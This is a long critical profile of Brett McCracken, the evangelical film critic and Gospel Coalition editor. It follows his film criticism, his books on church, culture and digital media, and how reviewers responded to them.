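# Brett McCracken: from film critic and author to senior editor at The Gospel Coalition

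## Education in film and theology, and early work as a critic

Brett McCracken is an American journalist, film critic and author, and a senior editor at The Gospel Coalition (TGC), a US-based organisation in the Reformed, or Calvinist, tradition that publishes articles, books and podcasts and runs conferences. He and TGC are part of evangelicalism, a Protestant movement that stresses the authority of the Bible, personal conversion and spreading the Christian message. He writes mainly for other Christians, to help them think harder about films, music and, more recently, technology. ReligionLink, a directory of sources for journalists who cover religion, lists him as an expert on Christian culture and entertainment.

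### Training and early jobs

McCracken grew up in Tulsa, Oklahoma, and Kansas City, Kansas. He told RAPT Interviews, a Christian interview series, that *The Thin Red Line*, Terrence Malick's 1998 film about the Second World War, made him want to be a critic. He saw it in high school, when he had been wondering what his faith had to do with anything outside Sunday church. He expected something like *Saving Private Ryan*, but the film was slow and meditative, with repeated questions in voiceover about where sin came from and how anyone gets out of it. He came out wanting to write about films from a Christian perspective.

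McCracken attended Wheaton College, an evangelical college in Illinois, where he reviewed films for the student newspaper in the early 2000s. In a 2013 interview with Biola University, he said he started writing for *Relevant*, a magazine for young Christians, and *Christianity Today*, a leading evangelical magazine, while still an undergraduate. He left Wheaton in about 2005 and moved to California, where he earned a master's degree in cinema and media studies at UCLA.

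One piece of McCracken's graduate work is public, a film school essay titled *Haskell Wexler, Medium Cool and the "Unscripted" Drama of 1968*. He posted it in 2015, after Wexler, a cinematographer and director, died. *Medium Cool* is Wexler's film about a television cameraman in Chicago, and he shot part of it by sending an actress, in character, through the real demonstrations at the 1968 Democratic convention. McCracken worked from an early script and from unused footage in UCLA's archives. He describes National Guard troops dressing up as hippies in June 1968 to rehearse for the riots, and compares their play-acting with the real tear gas that hit Wexler in August.

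Many reviewers in 1969 had found the film disjointed. McCracken answers that television news is itself disjointed, and that the film's form copies its subject. He draws on the media critic Neil Postman, who complained that broadcast news offers a world of "ands" with no "becauses", and whose work he would return to much later. The defence is a little too easy, since it would excuse almost any muddled film about television. McCracken's archival evidence shows that Wexler planned from the start to mix fiction with fact, but not that he planned for the result to be muddled.

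Biola, an evangelical university in Southern California, hired McCracken in 2008. He worked in its communications and marketing office, and by 2013 his duties included being managing editor of *Biola Magazine*, overseeing the university's social media, writing for the president's office and helping to launch a new centre for Christianity, culture and the arts. He also taught journalism as an adjunct. (The later critic of social media was, at this point, running it for an employer.)

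McCracken wrote criticism as a freelancer, on the side. In 2013 he was regularly reviewing films for *Christianity Today*, writing a column for *Converge Magazine* and contributing to the Christian site *Mere Orthodoxy*. He had also written for *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Washington Post*, CNN.com, *Huffington Post*, *Books & Culture* and the *Princeton Theological Review*. He told Biola that his model was C. S. Lewis, because Lewis put logic and depth into popular prose. He thought too few Christian journalists were trying to do the same.

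At Biola he also studied theology part-time at the university's Talbot School of Theology. By 2013 he had been working towards a master's degree for four years, had taken the last year off because he was too busy, and hoped to resume that spring. Author profiles at For the Church and 10ofThose that list his 2017 book as his newest still describe him as pursuing the degree. McCracken's own website now lists only Wheaton and UCLA, as does his C.S. Lewis Institute profile. None of these profiles records a graduation or a withdrawal. He probably did not finish, because someone who lists a master's degree in cinema and edits for a theological organisation would have little reason to leave out one in theology.

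### The film and the person behind it

McCracken described his critical method in 2026 on *Silicon Spiritualities*, a podcast from The Gospel Coalition. He said he had learned several approaches to criticism at UCLA, and he contrasted two of them. Critics who treat the film as a text rely almost entirely on close analysis of what is on the screen. Auteurist critics read a film through the person who made it, usually the director, and ask who these people are, why they are making this film and why they are making it this way. (*Auteur* is French for "author", and French critics made the approach famous in the 1950s.) McCracken said he had always taken the auteurist approach and found the person the more interesting part of any art.

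On the podcast, McCracken raised the old objection to auteurism that the director is only one of the hundreds of people who make a film. He answered that there are usually one or two people he can name and, at least in his head, thank. He compared this to a believer looking at the natural world and wanting a particular God to thank for it. This is a clear and rather touching account of why he cares about directors, but it is a weak reply to the objection, because being able to thank Steven Spielberg for a film does not show how much of it is Spielberg's doing.

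His other main idea about art comes from Lewis. At a 2005 conference in Oxford, he watched an actor perform Lewis's "The Weight of Glory" in the church where Lewis had preached it as a sermon in 1941. Lewis argued that beauty points beyond itself to God, and that people make an idol of a beautiful thing when they look no further than the thing itself. McCracken told RAPT Interviews that this gave him a way to enjoy the arts as worship and a vocabulary for talking about God with friends who did not share his faith.

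It also widened what he could recommend. On his blog, McCracken wrote that he longed for evangelicals to give up "Christian film" as a category and to meet God through great films, whether made by Christians or "pagans". This view partly conflicts with auteurism, because if beauty points to God regardless of who made it, the maker's own beliefs should matter less than an auteurist thinks.

McCracken told Southern Seminary, around the time of his 2017 book, that he didn't give his own reviews star ratings because he wanted to get past the question of whether a film was good or bad. He said that even bad films usually contain some idea worth discussing, and that Christians should respect filmmakers enough to grapple with what they were attempting. Magazine work did not always allow for this. *Christianity Today* ran stars with at least one of his reviews, and he complained on his blog that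 he had only a few hours to think about Christopher Nolan's *Interstellar* before his review was due.

### Malick, Maher and Coogler

McCracken's two ideas fit together best in Terrence Malick's films. He told RAPT Interviews that Malick was probably the most significant working Christian artist in any genre, and that he had called *The Tree of Life* (2011) the greatest Christian film ever made. He had explained his view of Malick in *Christianity Today* in May 2011, before he saw that film. Malick studied philosophy at Harvard and Oxford, and McCracken connects his films to Martin Heidegger's idea that people encounter the world through mood more than through reasoning. Heidegger's example was colour, which shines but disappears when someone measures its wavelengths. McCracken therefore advises viewers to experience a Malick film rather than try to solve it.

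He also admires the way Malick works. On the 2026 podcast, he said Malick shoots for hours outdoors in natural light, lets his actors improvise and sends the crew to film a thunderstorm if one appears. Malick shot his film about Jesus, *The Way of the Wind*, in 2019 and was still editing it in 2026.

The fullest example of the method is McCracken's review of *To the Wonder* for *Christianity Today* in April 2013. He noted on his blog that he had already seen the film three times. The plot is slight. Ben Affleck, with almost no dialogue, plays Neil, an American who falls in love with Marina in Paris and brings her and her daughter to Oklahoma. The relationship fails, and he takes up with an old friend. Marina then returns and they marry, but the relationship fails again.

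McCracken starts from Malick's life. In the early 1980s Malick lived in Paris, fell in love with a Frenchwoman who had a daughter, moved with them to Texas and married her. They divorced in 1998, and he later married a woman rumoured to be his high-school sweetheart. McCracken reads Neil as a portrait of Malick, and explains Neil's blankness as that of a man who would rather look at the world than be looked at. Malick also cut several well-known actors, including Rachel Weisz, from the finished film. McCracken takes this as a statement about the place of human beings in the cosmos, where seeing well matters more than being seen.

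McCracken then turns to the film's other main voice, Father Quintana, a priest who cannot feel God's presence but keeps visiting prisoners and the dying. McCracken takes from him the idea that Christian love is a command and does not depend on feeling. He also asks whether Malick's "glory" all around us is just nature worship, and decides it is not. He thinks the film's beauty points to the Christian God and stirs what theologians call the *sensus divinitatis*, an inborn sense that God exists.

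This works well where the film supplies the evidence, as it does with Quintana, who recites a prayer of St Patrick at length. It is more doubtful where McCracken reads doctrine into the editing, because directors who shoot far too much footage cut actors for many reasons. He is also very forgiving. He grants that the story can look repetitive and that the audience never gets to know the couple, but he counts neither as a fault and leaves it to viewers to be open to the film. He made a fairer point in a piece for *Mere Orthodoxy*, which The American Conservative quoted, when he complained that most other reviewers had failed to engage with the film's Christian elements.

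In October 2008 McCracken gave two stars in *Christianity Today* to *Religulous*, a documentary whose view of the world he rejects. In it, the comedian Bill Maher travels to interview believers, aiming to show that religion is dangerous nonsense. McCracken credits the film with style, clever cutting and some good jokes. His main criticism is that Maher picks easy targets, such as a creationist museum and a Bible theme park in Florida, so the audience can see each punchline coming and the argument proves very little. On his blog McCracken added that he had expected to leave offended but had mostly been bored.

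The rest of the review is weaker. McCracken says that Maher refused to talk to any opponent with nuance, although he has already mentioned Maher's interview with Francis Collins, a distinguished geneticist and a Christian. He objects that some 98 per cent of the world disagrees with Maher, a point about ticket sales that has no bearing on whether Maher is right. He also calls Maher "slightly greasy", which shows little of the respect he wanted Christians to have for filmmakers.

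He is much more patient with *Sinners*, Ryan Coogler's vampire film, which he reviewed for The Gospel Coalition in May 2025. In the film, twin gangsters come home to Mississippi and open a juke joint, and vampires gather outside on its first night. McCracken calls the film original and well made, and he thinks Coogler is right about temptation, which the film presents as people letting evil in. The vampires can attack only people who have invited them in or let them come close, and McCracken links this to the earlier scenes in which the twins recruit their staff with promises of money and freedom.

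McCracken disagrees with Coogler about what sin is. He writes that for a Christian, sin is "vertical", an offence against God's commands. In *Sinners* he finds only "horizontal" offences, against people's freedom and identity, so the twins' crimes come across as a fair response to the wrongs done to them. As evidence, he points to Sammie's guitar, which Coogler uses as the weapon in place of the crucifix of older vampire films. Sammie is a pastor's son whose father has told him to choose between the church and the blues. McCracken takes the swap to mean that Coogler trusts black music more than Christianity to keep evil away.

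McCracken says the sex scenes alone are reason enough for discerning Christians to avoid Coogler's film, and he objects that Coogler shows them as joyful and free. He had applied the same test twelve years earlier in his review of *To the Wonder*, which also has an adultery scene. In the parents' note under that review, he accepted the scene because Malick shows the adultery as wrong and as having consequences.

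McCracken calls himself an auteurist, but he says little about Coogler himself. He asks, as an auteurist would, what Coogler's posture towards Christianity is, and answers almost entirely from what appears on screen. The only guess about Coogler's life comes from the rapper Lecrae, whom McCracken quotes as suggesting that Coogler may be working through some hurt from a church.

McCracken then treats the film as evidence about the culture that made it a hit. He thinks it suggests that people today find it easier to believe in ghosts and spirits than to join a church. He tells readers not to play down the racial reasons some people have for leaving, but he says a more basic reason is that a church that challenges how people live makes them uncomfortable, and leaving relieves the discomfort. His example is Sammie, who leaves his father's church at the end for a life of music in Chicago. Because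 Coogler invented Sammie, the character can show what Coogler admires, but finding out why real people leave churches requires surveys and interviews. McCracken cites neither, though he points readers to a recent book on the subject.

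## Three books on church and culture: 2010 to 2017

McCracken wrote about why people leave churches long before he reviewed *Sinners*. That worry motivated his first book, *Hipster Christianity* (2010), and he returned to it in his third, *Uncomfortable* (2017). His second book, *Gray Matters* (2013), is a guide to food, drink and entertainment. He wrote the first two for the evangelical publisher Baker while he worked at Biola. He was a senior editor at The Gospel Coalition by the time Crossway published the third.

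### *Hipster Christianity* and the trouble with cool

The hipsters of the 2000s were mostly young city people who liked independent music, old clothes and craft beer, and disliked anything mainstream. McCracken's first book is about what happens to Christianity when churches try to look like them. It grew out of an article he wrote for *Relevant* in 2005. In *Brett McCracken on "Hipster Christianity"*, an interview with the Christian writer Rachel Held Evans, he said that about half the research was reading and half was fieldwork. Over roughly a year he visited about 15 churches in America and Europe, and he describes seven at length.

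He set out the argument for a wider audience in *Hipster Faith*, a *Christianity Today* cover story of September 2010. It begins with the hippies who converted in the late 1960s and started Christian coffeehouses, communes and rock bands. By the 1990s their movement had become an industry that sold festivals, T-shirts and bracelets to church teenagers. Christian hipsters grew up on these products and found them embarrassing. McCracken notices that the hippies had come into the church from outside and gradually dropped their old customs, while the hipsters started inside it and wanted to get out into secular culture with their faith intact.

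Some of what McCracken found was meant to shock. At Mars Hill Church in Seattle, he heard the pastor, Mark Driscoll, describe an "ancient striptease" in the Song of Solomon and advise wives to undress with the lights on. Other churches met in nightclubs or ran outings to microbreweries. But at Resurrection Presbyterian in Brooklyn, one singer and one instrumentalist performed old hymns, and nearly everyone there was under 35. McCracken calls churches like this one authentically hip because they resemble their neighbourhoods. He says the "wannabe" churches, often suburban megachurches, copy the style because they are afraid of being left behind.

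McCracken's main claim, as he told Biola University, is that younger evangelicals overcorrected. He thinks they were right to reject their parents' generation's view that secular culture was evil. He credits Christian hipsters with caring about the poor and enjoying art, food and the natural world. But he objects that drinking, smoking and swearing had become ways to prove one was not the sort of Christian who condemned secular culture. He writes that some Christian hipsters had become as hard to tell from secular hipsters as megachurches were from secular suburbia.

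He also thinks cool is a bad fit for Christianity in principle. He told Evans that cool is self-absorbed, exclusive and short-lived, and that a few of the churches he visited were so full of well-dressed people that he felt like an outsider. He included himself in the criticism. As a teenager at Christian rock concerts he had hoped Christianity could be cool, and he still shared the hipsters' interest in books, ideas and social justice. The book's website had a joke quiz that gave visitors a "Christian Hipster Quotient", and Evans scored 85 out of 120.

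The book reached a national audience through an opinion piece in *The Wall Street Journal* on 13 August 2010. In *The Perils of 'Wannabe Cool' Christianity*, McCracken (2010) wrote as a 27-year-old member of the generation pastors feared losing. He cited a 2007 study by Lifeway Research, a Christian polling organisation, that found 70 per cent of Protestants aged 18 to 22 stop going to church regularly. He made fun of churches' attempts to keep young people, including $80 haircuts for pastors and a webcam that followed one pastor around the clock for five weeks. He concluded that his generation does not "want cool as much as we want real".

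John Wilson, who edited *Books & Culture*, a review McCracken had written for, was not impressed. In *Adventures in the McCrackenverse*, Wilson (2010) asked how McCracken knew that these image overhauls were increasing, who was supposed to be leading them, and why two serious Christian books about sex should count as evidence of a trend. These are good questions. The Lifeway figure shows that young people leave churches, but not that fashionable churches lose more of them than plain ones do. McCracken's 15 churches cannot show this either, since he went to many of them because they were fashionable.

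The piece was still very popular. Tony Jones noted in a hostile Patheos post, *Are You a "Hipster Christian"?*, that the piece had more than 22,000 "likes" on Facebook. McCracken told Biola that *The New Yorker*, *The Washington Post* and *Details* all covered the book. The cover story drew more comments than anything else in its issue of *Christianity Today*, and 54 per cent of readers who responded were against it, according to the magazine's *Readers Write* page (2010).

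### Posers and bohemians

The Christian philosopher James K. A. Smith wrote the most serious review, *Poser Christianity* (2010), in *The Other Journal*. He starts with his teenage years as a BMX rider, when he and his friends despised the posers, rich kids who owned the best bikes and never rode them. Smith argues that McCracken has a dozen words for cool but lacks the word "poser", and so treats everyone who looks like a hipster as someone trying to be cool.

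Smith says he knows young Christians of a different kind, whom he calls bohemians. They buy second-hand clothes because they object to how the clothing industry treats its workers, and because they are fairly poor. Some share households, giving up a good deal of privacy. He says they read Wendell Berry and Flannery O'Connor because the books are good. His deeper complaint is that McCracken has no theology of culture, meaning an account of what God wants for institutions and economies as well as individual souls. So McCracken worries about young Christians drinking and smoking, while Smith's friends worry about evangelical support for torture and war.

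Smith is also rather rude, guessing that McCracken spent his youth-group years trying to be one of the cool kids. Matthew Lee Anderson, the founder of *Mere Orthodoxy*, replied on the site with *Hipsters, Bohemians, and Jamie Smith*, which quotes passages where McCracken praises the young activists. In one, McCracken concedes that their interest in serving others may be trendy but says it "can really only be a good thing". Anderson added that a college education does not protect anyone from fashion, because universities have fashions too. He posted Smith's reply as *Hipster Christians*. In it, Smith agreed with McCracken that relevance had become an idol for evangelicals, and pointed out that Anderson had not addressed the charge of individualism.

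Smith overstates his case about the posers. The reviewer for Christ and Pop Culture, in *The Most Popular Posts of 2010*, found that McCracken does separate people who want "cool points" from people who love good things, but only at the end and after much confusion. The charge of individualism is harder to answer, and McCracken did not really answer it. When *Christianity Today* asked him about the pushback three years later, he said that some critics had put words in his mouth and that he had never meant to disparage the theology of culture. This did not address Smith's complaint that he lacked one.

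McCracken returned to the theme in *The Washington Post* in July 2013, replying to an article by Evans on why Millennials were leaving the church. She had suggested that church leaders sit down with young people and ask what they were looking for. The Pietist Schoolman's *How Not to Speak for a Generation* (2013), a blog post also critical of Evans, quotes his counter-proposal that Millennials take their pastors and parents out for coffee and listen to them. Episcopal Café's *Keep church "uncool"* quotes his line that Millennials "do not have everything figured out". This is sensible, but it undercuts the *Journal* piece, where he spoke for what young people want from church on the grounds that he was one of them.

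### *Gray Matters*, between legalism and liberty

*Hipster Christianity* described a problem but gave little advice on what to do instead. McCracken called *Gray Matters* the "how-to guidebook". It covers Christians' consumption of food, pop music, films and alcohol. He contrasts legalism, which forbids what the Bible leaves open, with a careless kind of liberty, which treats whatever the Bible does not forbid as harmless. In "Gray Matters", a March 2013 article about the book in *Mere Orthodoxy*, he argued that this liberty turns into "legalism in the opposite direction", because people who must show that they are free are also following a rule.

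McCracken's main biblical text is Romans 14, where Paul writes to Christians who disagree about whether they may eat meat. Paul says that no food is unclean in itself, but that it is unclean for anyone who believes it is. He also tells those who eat freely to hold back when their eating would make another believer stumble. McCracken concludes that one person may rightly do what another should not, and that people should consider how their choices affect those around them.

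Suppose two men from the same church are each offered a beer at a barbecue. McCracken first asks whether the Bible forbids it. The Bible forbids drunkenness, but he points out that it often treats wine as a sign of joy and blessing, so one beer is allowed. Next he asks whether the drink is likely to lead this particular person into sin. The first man can safely have one, but the second used to drink heavily and knows that one beer leads to more, so he should refuse. The first man should also consider the community. If his drinking will make the evening harder for his friend, he has a good reason to have lemonade, even though the beer is allowed.

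If the friend is not there, the first man still has to ask why he is drinking. He may simply enjoy the beer and be grateful to God. But if he mainly wants people to see that he is not an uptight Christian, he has the fault McCracken found in the hipsters. A man who can't comfortably turn the beer down is not using his liberty. McCracken's *Mere Orthodoxy* piece "Are You Free to NOT Drink?" is about what happens when the freedom to drink goes from a "nice to have" to a "must have".

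These tests work well for the two men at the barbecue but are less useful for a whole congregation, where somebody will nearly always be struggling with alcohol. If everyone must abstain for that person's sake, the church is effectively banning alcohol again, but if only close friends must, somebody has to decide who counts as close. McCracken admits that the answers are "not simple or easy", and thinks Christians gain from having to discuss them.

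McCracken offers a similar grid for films, with headings such as "What Is Your Weakness?" and "Is It Beneficial?". In a mostly warm review for *Christianity Today*, the theologian Owen Strachan thought McCracken's approach to explicit films owed more to freedom than to holiness. Strachan was sure he could watch bleak and bawdy television but doubted he needed to. He quoted Paul's remark that "all things are lawful" but not all are helpful. This is very close to McCracken's "Is It Beneficial?", so the two men agree on the test but disagree about how much good a film has to do to pass it.

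In November 2013 *Salon* republished an AlterNet article by Amanda Marcotte, *5 Christian "hipsters" trying to make fundamentalism look cool*. Marcotte (2013) listed McCracken with the American football player Tim Tebow and three others. She allowed that McCracken came closest of the five to being cool, since he liked Arcade Fire, *Breaking Bad* and good beer. But she called his politics misogynist and homophobic, citing his description of same-sex marriage as a "moral distortion" and his attack on Barack Obama's "far-left stances on abortion".

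McCracken told Biola that he drew attacks like this because he did not fit the usual categories. He said *Salon* "couldn't handle" an Arcade Fire fan who opposed legalising gay marriage. I don't think the article supports his explanation.

Marcotte argued that McCracken's taste was packaging for his politics, and that readers should judge the politics. She was less fair when she presented him as a promoter of cool Christianity, because she knew that his first book criticised it.

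### *Uncomfortable* and the imperfect church

In *Gray Matters* McCracken wanted Christians to be better consumers of culture. Nick Olson, writing for Christ and Pop Culture, praised his defence of the word "consumption" and connected the word with Jesus's description of himself as true food and drink. *Uncomfortable* criticises Christians who approach church as consumers. The two books are compatible, because a person can choose films by taste and still be wrong to choose a church that way.

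McCracken opens the book with a long description of his own dream church, which includes a group that samples rare Scotch. He then rejects the fantasy. In *Uncomfortable*, a review for The Gospel Coalition's journal *Themelios*, Risner quotes him calling the exercise "flat-out gospel denial". The first half of the book covers beliefs that people find hard, such as God's wrath and Christian sexual ethics. The second covers the difficulties of belonging to a church, including awkward people, unfamiliar worship and submission to authority.

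The reasoning is clearest in *The Danger of "Church Shopping"* (McCracken, 2017), an article he wrote that June for 9Marks, a ministry that advises churches. McCracken draws on the philosopher Charles Taylor's account of how Western people stopped taking their religion from society and began choosing a denomination, then came to expect faith to fit their personal spiritual path. He argues that no church can meet this last expectation. Each member's path is different, so a church that tries to follow them all loses its centre, and every member will still find something to dislike and either keep shopping or give up on church. He compares such a church to a declining sport that keeps changing its rules to attract players until nobody can see what was good about the game.

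His alternative is to commit to the nearest church that is faithful to the Bible and offers a chance to grow and serve. In an excerpt on his website, *"How it Fits Me" is the Wrong Criteria*, he uses his own church in Brea, California, as an example. He writes that the music was too loud for him. As an introvert he disliked praying aloud with strangers, and as someone raised Southern Baptist he was uneasy about the church's openness to the Holy Spirit. He and his wife had still grown there. He compares belonging to a church to marriage, which works only when both people are committed to more than their own satisfaction.

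This partly answers Smith's old charge of individualism, since McCracken now attacks individualism by name and asks Christians to accept the authority of a community. It leaves the other half of the charge unanswered, because Smith was asking about economies and governments, and the community McCracken has in mind is the local congregation.

*Uncomfortable* won the 2018 Christian Living award from the ECPA, an association of Christian publishers, according to The Portobello Bookshop's page for the book. Reviewers liked the message more than the execution. Publishers Weekly's review, *Uncomfortable*, found the advice wise but the tone sometimes scolding. In *The Other Side of Uncomfortable*, published in *The Englewood Review of Books*, Erin Wasinger complained that McCracken spends half the book on doctrine before he reaches community. She also wanted stories that show what people gain by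 staying, such as one about an older couple who stay at a new church although they hate the music.

Risner, a pastor, thought the cheerful references to alcohol were insensitive to readers with a history of addiction. The whisky group is a weak example because it belongs to a fantasy that McCracken rejects, but Risner says the references appear throughout the book. If so, McCracken neglected his own advice in *Gray Matters* to consider people who struggle.

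A larger objection is that discomfort can be a sign that a church is harmful. The Gospel Coalition's own reviewer, a pastor's child who had seen churches turn destructive, was uncomfortable with the chapter on authority and noted that it had "no caveat" for people who keep their independence to protect themselves. The reviewer welcomed the challenge, though someone with worse experiences might reasonably see a warning in it.

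McCracken does accept that people should sometimes leave a church. Wasinger notes that the chapter on commitment lists red flags. In *When to Leave a Church and How to Find a New One*, a post that accompanied the book, McCracken says that members should stay if the discomfort stretches them, but that leaving is right if it is "toxic". The two are hard to tell apart from inside a church, particularly for someone who has just read that frustration and pain are how Christians grow.

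He gave more detail in a companion article, Crossway's *7 Good Reasons to Leave a Church*. The reasons are that the church has abandoned orthodox belief, puts politics before Jesus, does not change anyone, is too far away, offers no way to serve, has leaders the member cannot submit to, or has become homogeneous and inward-looking. The seventh reason would apply to Resurrection Presbyterian, the Brooklyn church he had held up as authentic in 2010, if its congregation was still nearly all under 35. The list does not include abuse, so a member with a bullying pastor would have to use the sixth reason, which McCracken explains mainly as a churchgoer's inability to defer to authority.

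## The Gospel Coalition, The Wisdom Pyramid and the turn to technology

In July 2017, after nine years at Biola, McCracken told the university's president that he was leaving to become a senior editor at The Gospel Coalition. He writes in *Gospel Continuity*, a post on his website, that he had tears in his eyes and had not been looking for a new job.

TGC runs one of the largest Christian websites in the world, according to *Collin Hansen (BSJ03)* (2021), a Medill Magazine note on its editor in chief. Each of its editors writes and commissions articles on a few subjects. A staff list from about 2016, in The Gospel Coalition's *TGC Welcomes Three New Editors*, does not include McCracken and shows an assistant editor covering both arts and culture and international outreach. McCracken now edits arts and culture, and the criticism he wrote on the side at Biola has become part of his job. He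 told RAPT Interviews that he handles films, television, music and visual art, and also compiles playlists, including one for Holy Week.

He later became TGC's director of communications as well. Collin Hansen introduced him with that title in the podcast interview *The Dangers of a Diet Based on Digital Junk Food* in early 2021, when *The Wisdom Pyramid* was new. Hansen was still the press contact when TGC announced a new president in January 2020 (The Gospel Coalition, 2020), so McCracken probably took on the role between then and early 2021.

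### An information diet

In *The Wisdom Pyramid, Part II*, an interview with Benjamin Morris for the Presbyterian magazine *byFaith*, McCracken traced the idea for his fourth book to a conference in Portland that had asked him in 2017 how a Christian can find joy in a world of fake news. He made a slide showing a food pyramid for information, and people in the audience photographed it and posted it on Instagram. Mark Vroegop, a pastor whom The Gospel Coalition (2025) later chose as its president, used the diagram the Sunday after he first saw it. Crossway published the book in 2021.

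In *The Wisdom Pyramid*, McCracken argues that people have more and more information and less and less wisdom. He blames three habits, which he describes as eating too much, too fast and only what tastes good.

McCracken says too much information makes people anxious and indecisive. A parent who wants to get a baby to sleep finds a different method on every blog and no good way to choose between them. Speed makes this worse because websites compete to comment first and publish mistakes. He thinks that when even *The New York Times* and the Centers for Disease Control get things wrong in a hurry, people stop trusting anyone but themselves.

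That leaves them with their own tastes, which search engines and social media already cater to. McCracken compares this to restaurants where customers design their own pizza. His own pizzas nearly always disappoint him, and he would have done better to trust the chef. He also thinks personalised feeds make arguments harder to settle, because two people who have read entirely different news have few facts in common. He sees the same habit in the church shoppers he had criticised in *Uncomfortable*, and compares them to Netflix viewers who drop a series after two episodes.

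Most readers will recognise these habits, but McCracken's evidence that they are making people ill is weaker. He asked forty college students whether their smartphones had made them better, happier or healthier, and three raised their hands. He cites the psychologist Jean Twenge, who found that depression and loneliness among teenagers rose after the iPhone appeared in 2007, and he writes that this is surely "not a coincidence". The timing fits, but much else changed in those years. He also mentions falling American life expectancy, which he attributes largely to suicide and drug overdoses, but he gives no reason to connect overdoses with reading too much news.

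McCracken's remedy depends on a distinction between information, knowledge and wisdom. He treats information and knowledge as facts that a person holds and organises, and wisdom as living rightly out of love and reverence for God. A man whose father is dying can look up the illness and learn enough to compare the treatments, but he won't learn from this how to be patient at the bedside or when to stop asking for another operation. On The Gospel Coalition's podcast, McCracken said that wisdom is "categorically" different from the other two, and that he often sums it up as "wisdom is worship".

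McCracken thinks a better diet of information can make people wiser by forming them, because whatever they take in day after day shapes what they love. He therefore cares more about the habit of reading than about the facts a reader picks up.

A harder problem is that McCracken says only Christianity provides the wisdom the world needs, yet he borrows much of his diagnosis from Neil Postman, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the literacy researcher Maryanne Wolf, none of whom he cites for their faith. Their understanding of what technology does to people, and of how people should live with it, looks a lot like the discernment he hopes his readers will acquire, even if he could call it knowledge rather than wisdom.

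### From the Bible to the internet

In 1992 the US Department of Agriculture published a food pyramid with the foods to eat most at the base and fats, oils and sweets at the tip. From bottom to top, the six layers of McCracken's version are the Bible, the church, nature, books, beauty, and the internet and social media.

In *Explaining the Order of the Wisdom Pyramid's Levels*, a post on his website, McCracken gives two reasons for the order of the layers: the lower ones are closer to God, and they generally last longer. The Bible is at the base because he believes it is God's own word and the only infallible source. In Crossway's podcast interview *Inherent Dangers of the Information Age*, he adds that the Bible serves as a check on the layers above it. A reader who is unsure about an idea in a novel can compare it with scripture, and McCracken thinks this makes Christians freer to read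 widely.

The church comes next because God is present among his people, and because a congregation puts its members next to people they did not choose. Nature is third because God made it directly and people cannot adjust it to suit themselves. McCracken gives the example of a rainstorm, which is unaffected by disputes over who won the 2020 election.

Books and beauty are both largely human work. McCracken values books because they counter all three bad habits. In an extract on The Gospel Coalition's site, he says a book keeps the reader on one subject for a long time, following another person's thinking. He recommends old books and books by people the reader disagrees with. By beauty he means the arts, including films and music. He argues that God chose to reveal himself through poetry and stories rather than bullet points, and that art slows people down because it has no immediate use.

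Strikingly for a film critic, McCracken puts the arts next to the top. He told Crossway that he knows from working with artists that they are often tempted to treat every truth as open to question. In his 2017 diagram, beauty shared a level with nature and ranked ahead of books. He moved it up because people can lie in what they make, though he says he could still be persuaded to swap it with books. He probably should be open to this, since Bach's cantatas have outlasted most books and people can lie in books too.

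The internet is at the top, in the place of sweets, because its makers design it to be addictive and because a post is forgotten in a day. This layer fits the scheme least well, since the internet delivers material that may belong lower down. Someone who reads Isaiah on a phone, for example, is using the top and bottom layers at once. A partial answer is to read the Bible on paper, which McCracken recommends, according to Publishers Weekly's *The Wisdom Pyramid* (2020), a trade review that found the book "rudimentary" but helpful.

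### The pyramid in use

A hypothetical nurse wakes to her phone alarm and reads the news and Instagram in bed for twenty minutes. At lunch she spends half an hour on an argument about a protest in another country. In the evening she can't find anything to watch on Netflix, so she watches two episodes of whatever it suggests while answering messages. She takes the phone to bed and scrolls until midnight. She has spent over three hours on screens and finished nothing she set out to read or see.

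To follow McCracken, the nurse would start by moving her phone out of the bedroom. He told RAPT Interviews that he stopped keeping his there while writing the book, and that he tries not to touch a device for the first hour of the day. On good days he spends up to half an hour in a chair with the Bible, a devotional book and prayer, though with small children he sometimes gets only two minutes. The nurse would buy an alarm clock, read the Bible for twenty minutes after breakfast, and walk for half an hour at lunch without her phone.

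In a talk on The Gospel Coalition's podcast, McCracken advised people to go online for a purpose, stay only as long as they need to and then leave. For example, a woman might go online for twenty minutes after work to pay a bill and answer her sister. While online, she learns that a man from her church is home from hospital, so she takes him dinner and stays for forty minutes. Then she watches a film she picked out at the weekend, with her phone in another room, and reads a novel in bed for half an hour.

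This is clearly a better day, but the way she divides her time doesn't match the pyramid. The Bible and the internet get twenty minutes each, and the film gets the most time. McCracken told Crossway that the diagram is not a timetable, and that he doubts anyone will spend most of a day in the Bible. The width of a layer stands for its importance, so the nurse should judge the film by what she read that morning. This is sensible, but the original food pyramid did tell people how many servings to eat, and McCracken's introduction promises to say what to take in and "in what proportions".

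In Christianity Today's *After Binging on the Internet in 2020* (2021), the theologian John Dyer also questions the pyramid's idea of importance, arguing that the top layers influence the bottom ones. His example is a man in the Dallas area who complained about his pastor's sermons on Micah and asked for "more Paul and less prophets". Micah's concern for justice apparently sounded like views the man had learned online to dislike. Dyer says the man would probably put the Bible at the base of his own pyramid without noticing how much the internet influenced the way he read it.

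McCracken, an elder at his church, told Morris about members who knew more about an obscure argument on Twitter than about people in the congregation who needed help. He thinks the internet had "catechized" them, or trained them as a church trains new believers. His safeguard is to check everything against scripture, but the man in Dallas could do that every day and always find support for his own views.

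The church layer helps more, because the pastor preached on Micah anyway and the man had to listen to a book he would not have chosen. Dyer's criticism therefore applies more to the diagram, where each layer rests on the one below, than to McCracken's advice to spend less time online and more with a congregation. That advice still assumes that the congregation gets its own ideas from somewhere better than the internet.

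Dyer rightly adds that the pyramid has no place for relationships outside the church. It also leaves out family, although much of Proverbs is a father's advice to his son. McCracken dedicated the book to Jeff McCracken, "who taught me to love wisdom".

### Postman, McLuhan and the smartphone

*Available Now*, on McCracken's website, dates his focus on the digital age to *The Wisdom Pyramid*, but the interest seems to be older. He used Postman's criticism of television news in his film school essay on *Medium Cool*, then applied it in the 2021 book to social media feeds, where an obituary sits beside a holiday photograph. He does not mention the essay when he explains how he came to write about technology, so the connection is an inference.

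Postman's *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985) argued that television was turning news, politics and religion into entertainment. Postman drew on Marshall McLuhan, a Canadian theorist who held that a medium changes people more through its form than its content. A psalm has the same words on paper and on a phone, but the phone may interrupt the reader with a notification. Travis Fleming, in *Book Review*, quotes McCracken's complaint that many Christians naively treat technology as a neutral tool for mission, a view he counters with Postman "following McLuhan". McCracken probably learned McLuhan's ideas mainly from Postman, whom he cites far more often. On TGC's podcast he credited both men with the view that every technology brings gains and losses, and said he wished Christians would be neither gloomy nor naive about technology.

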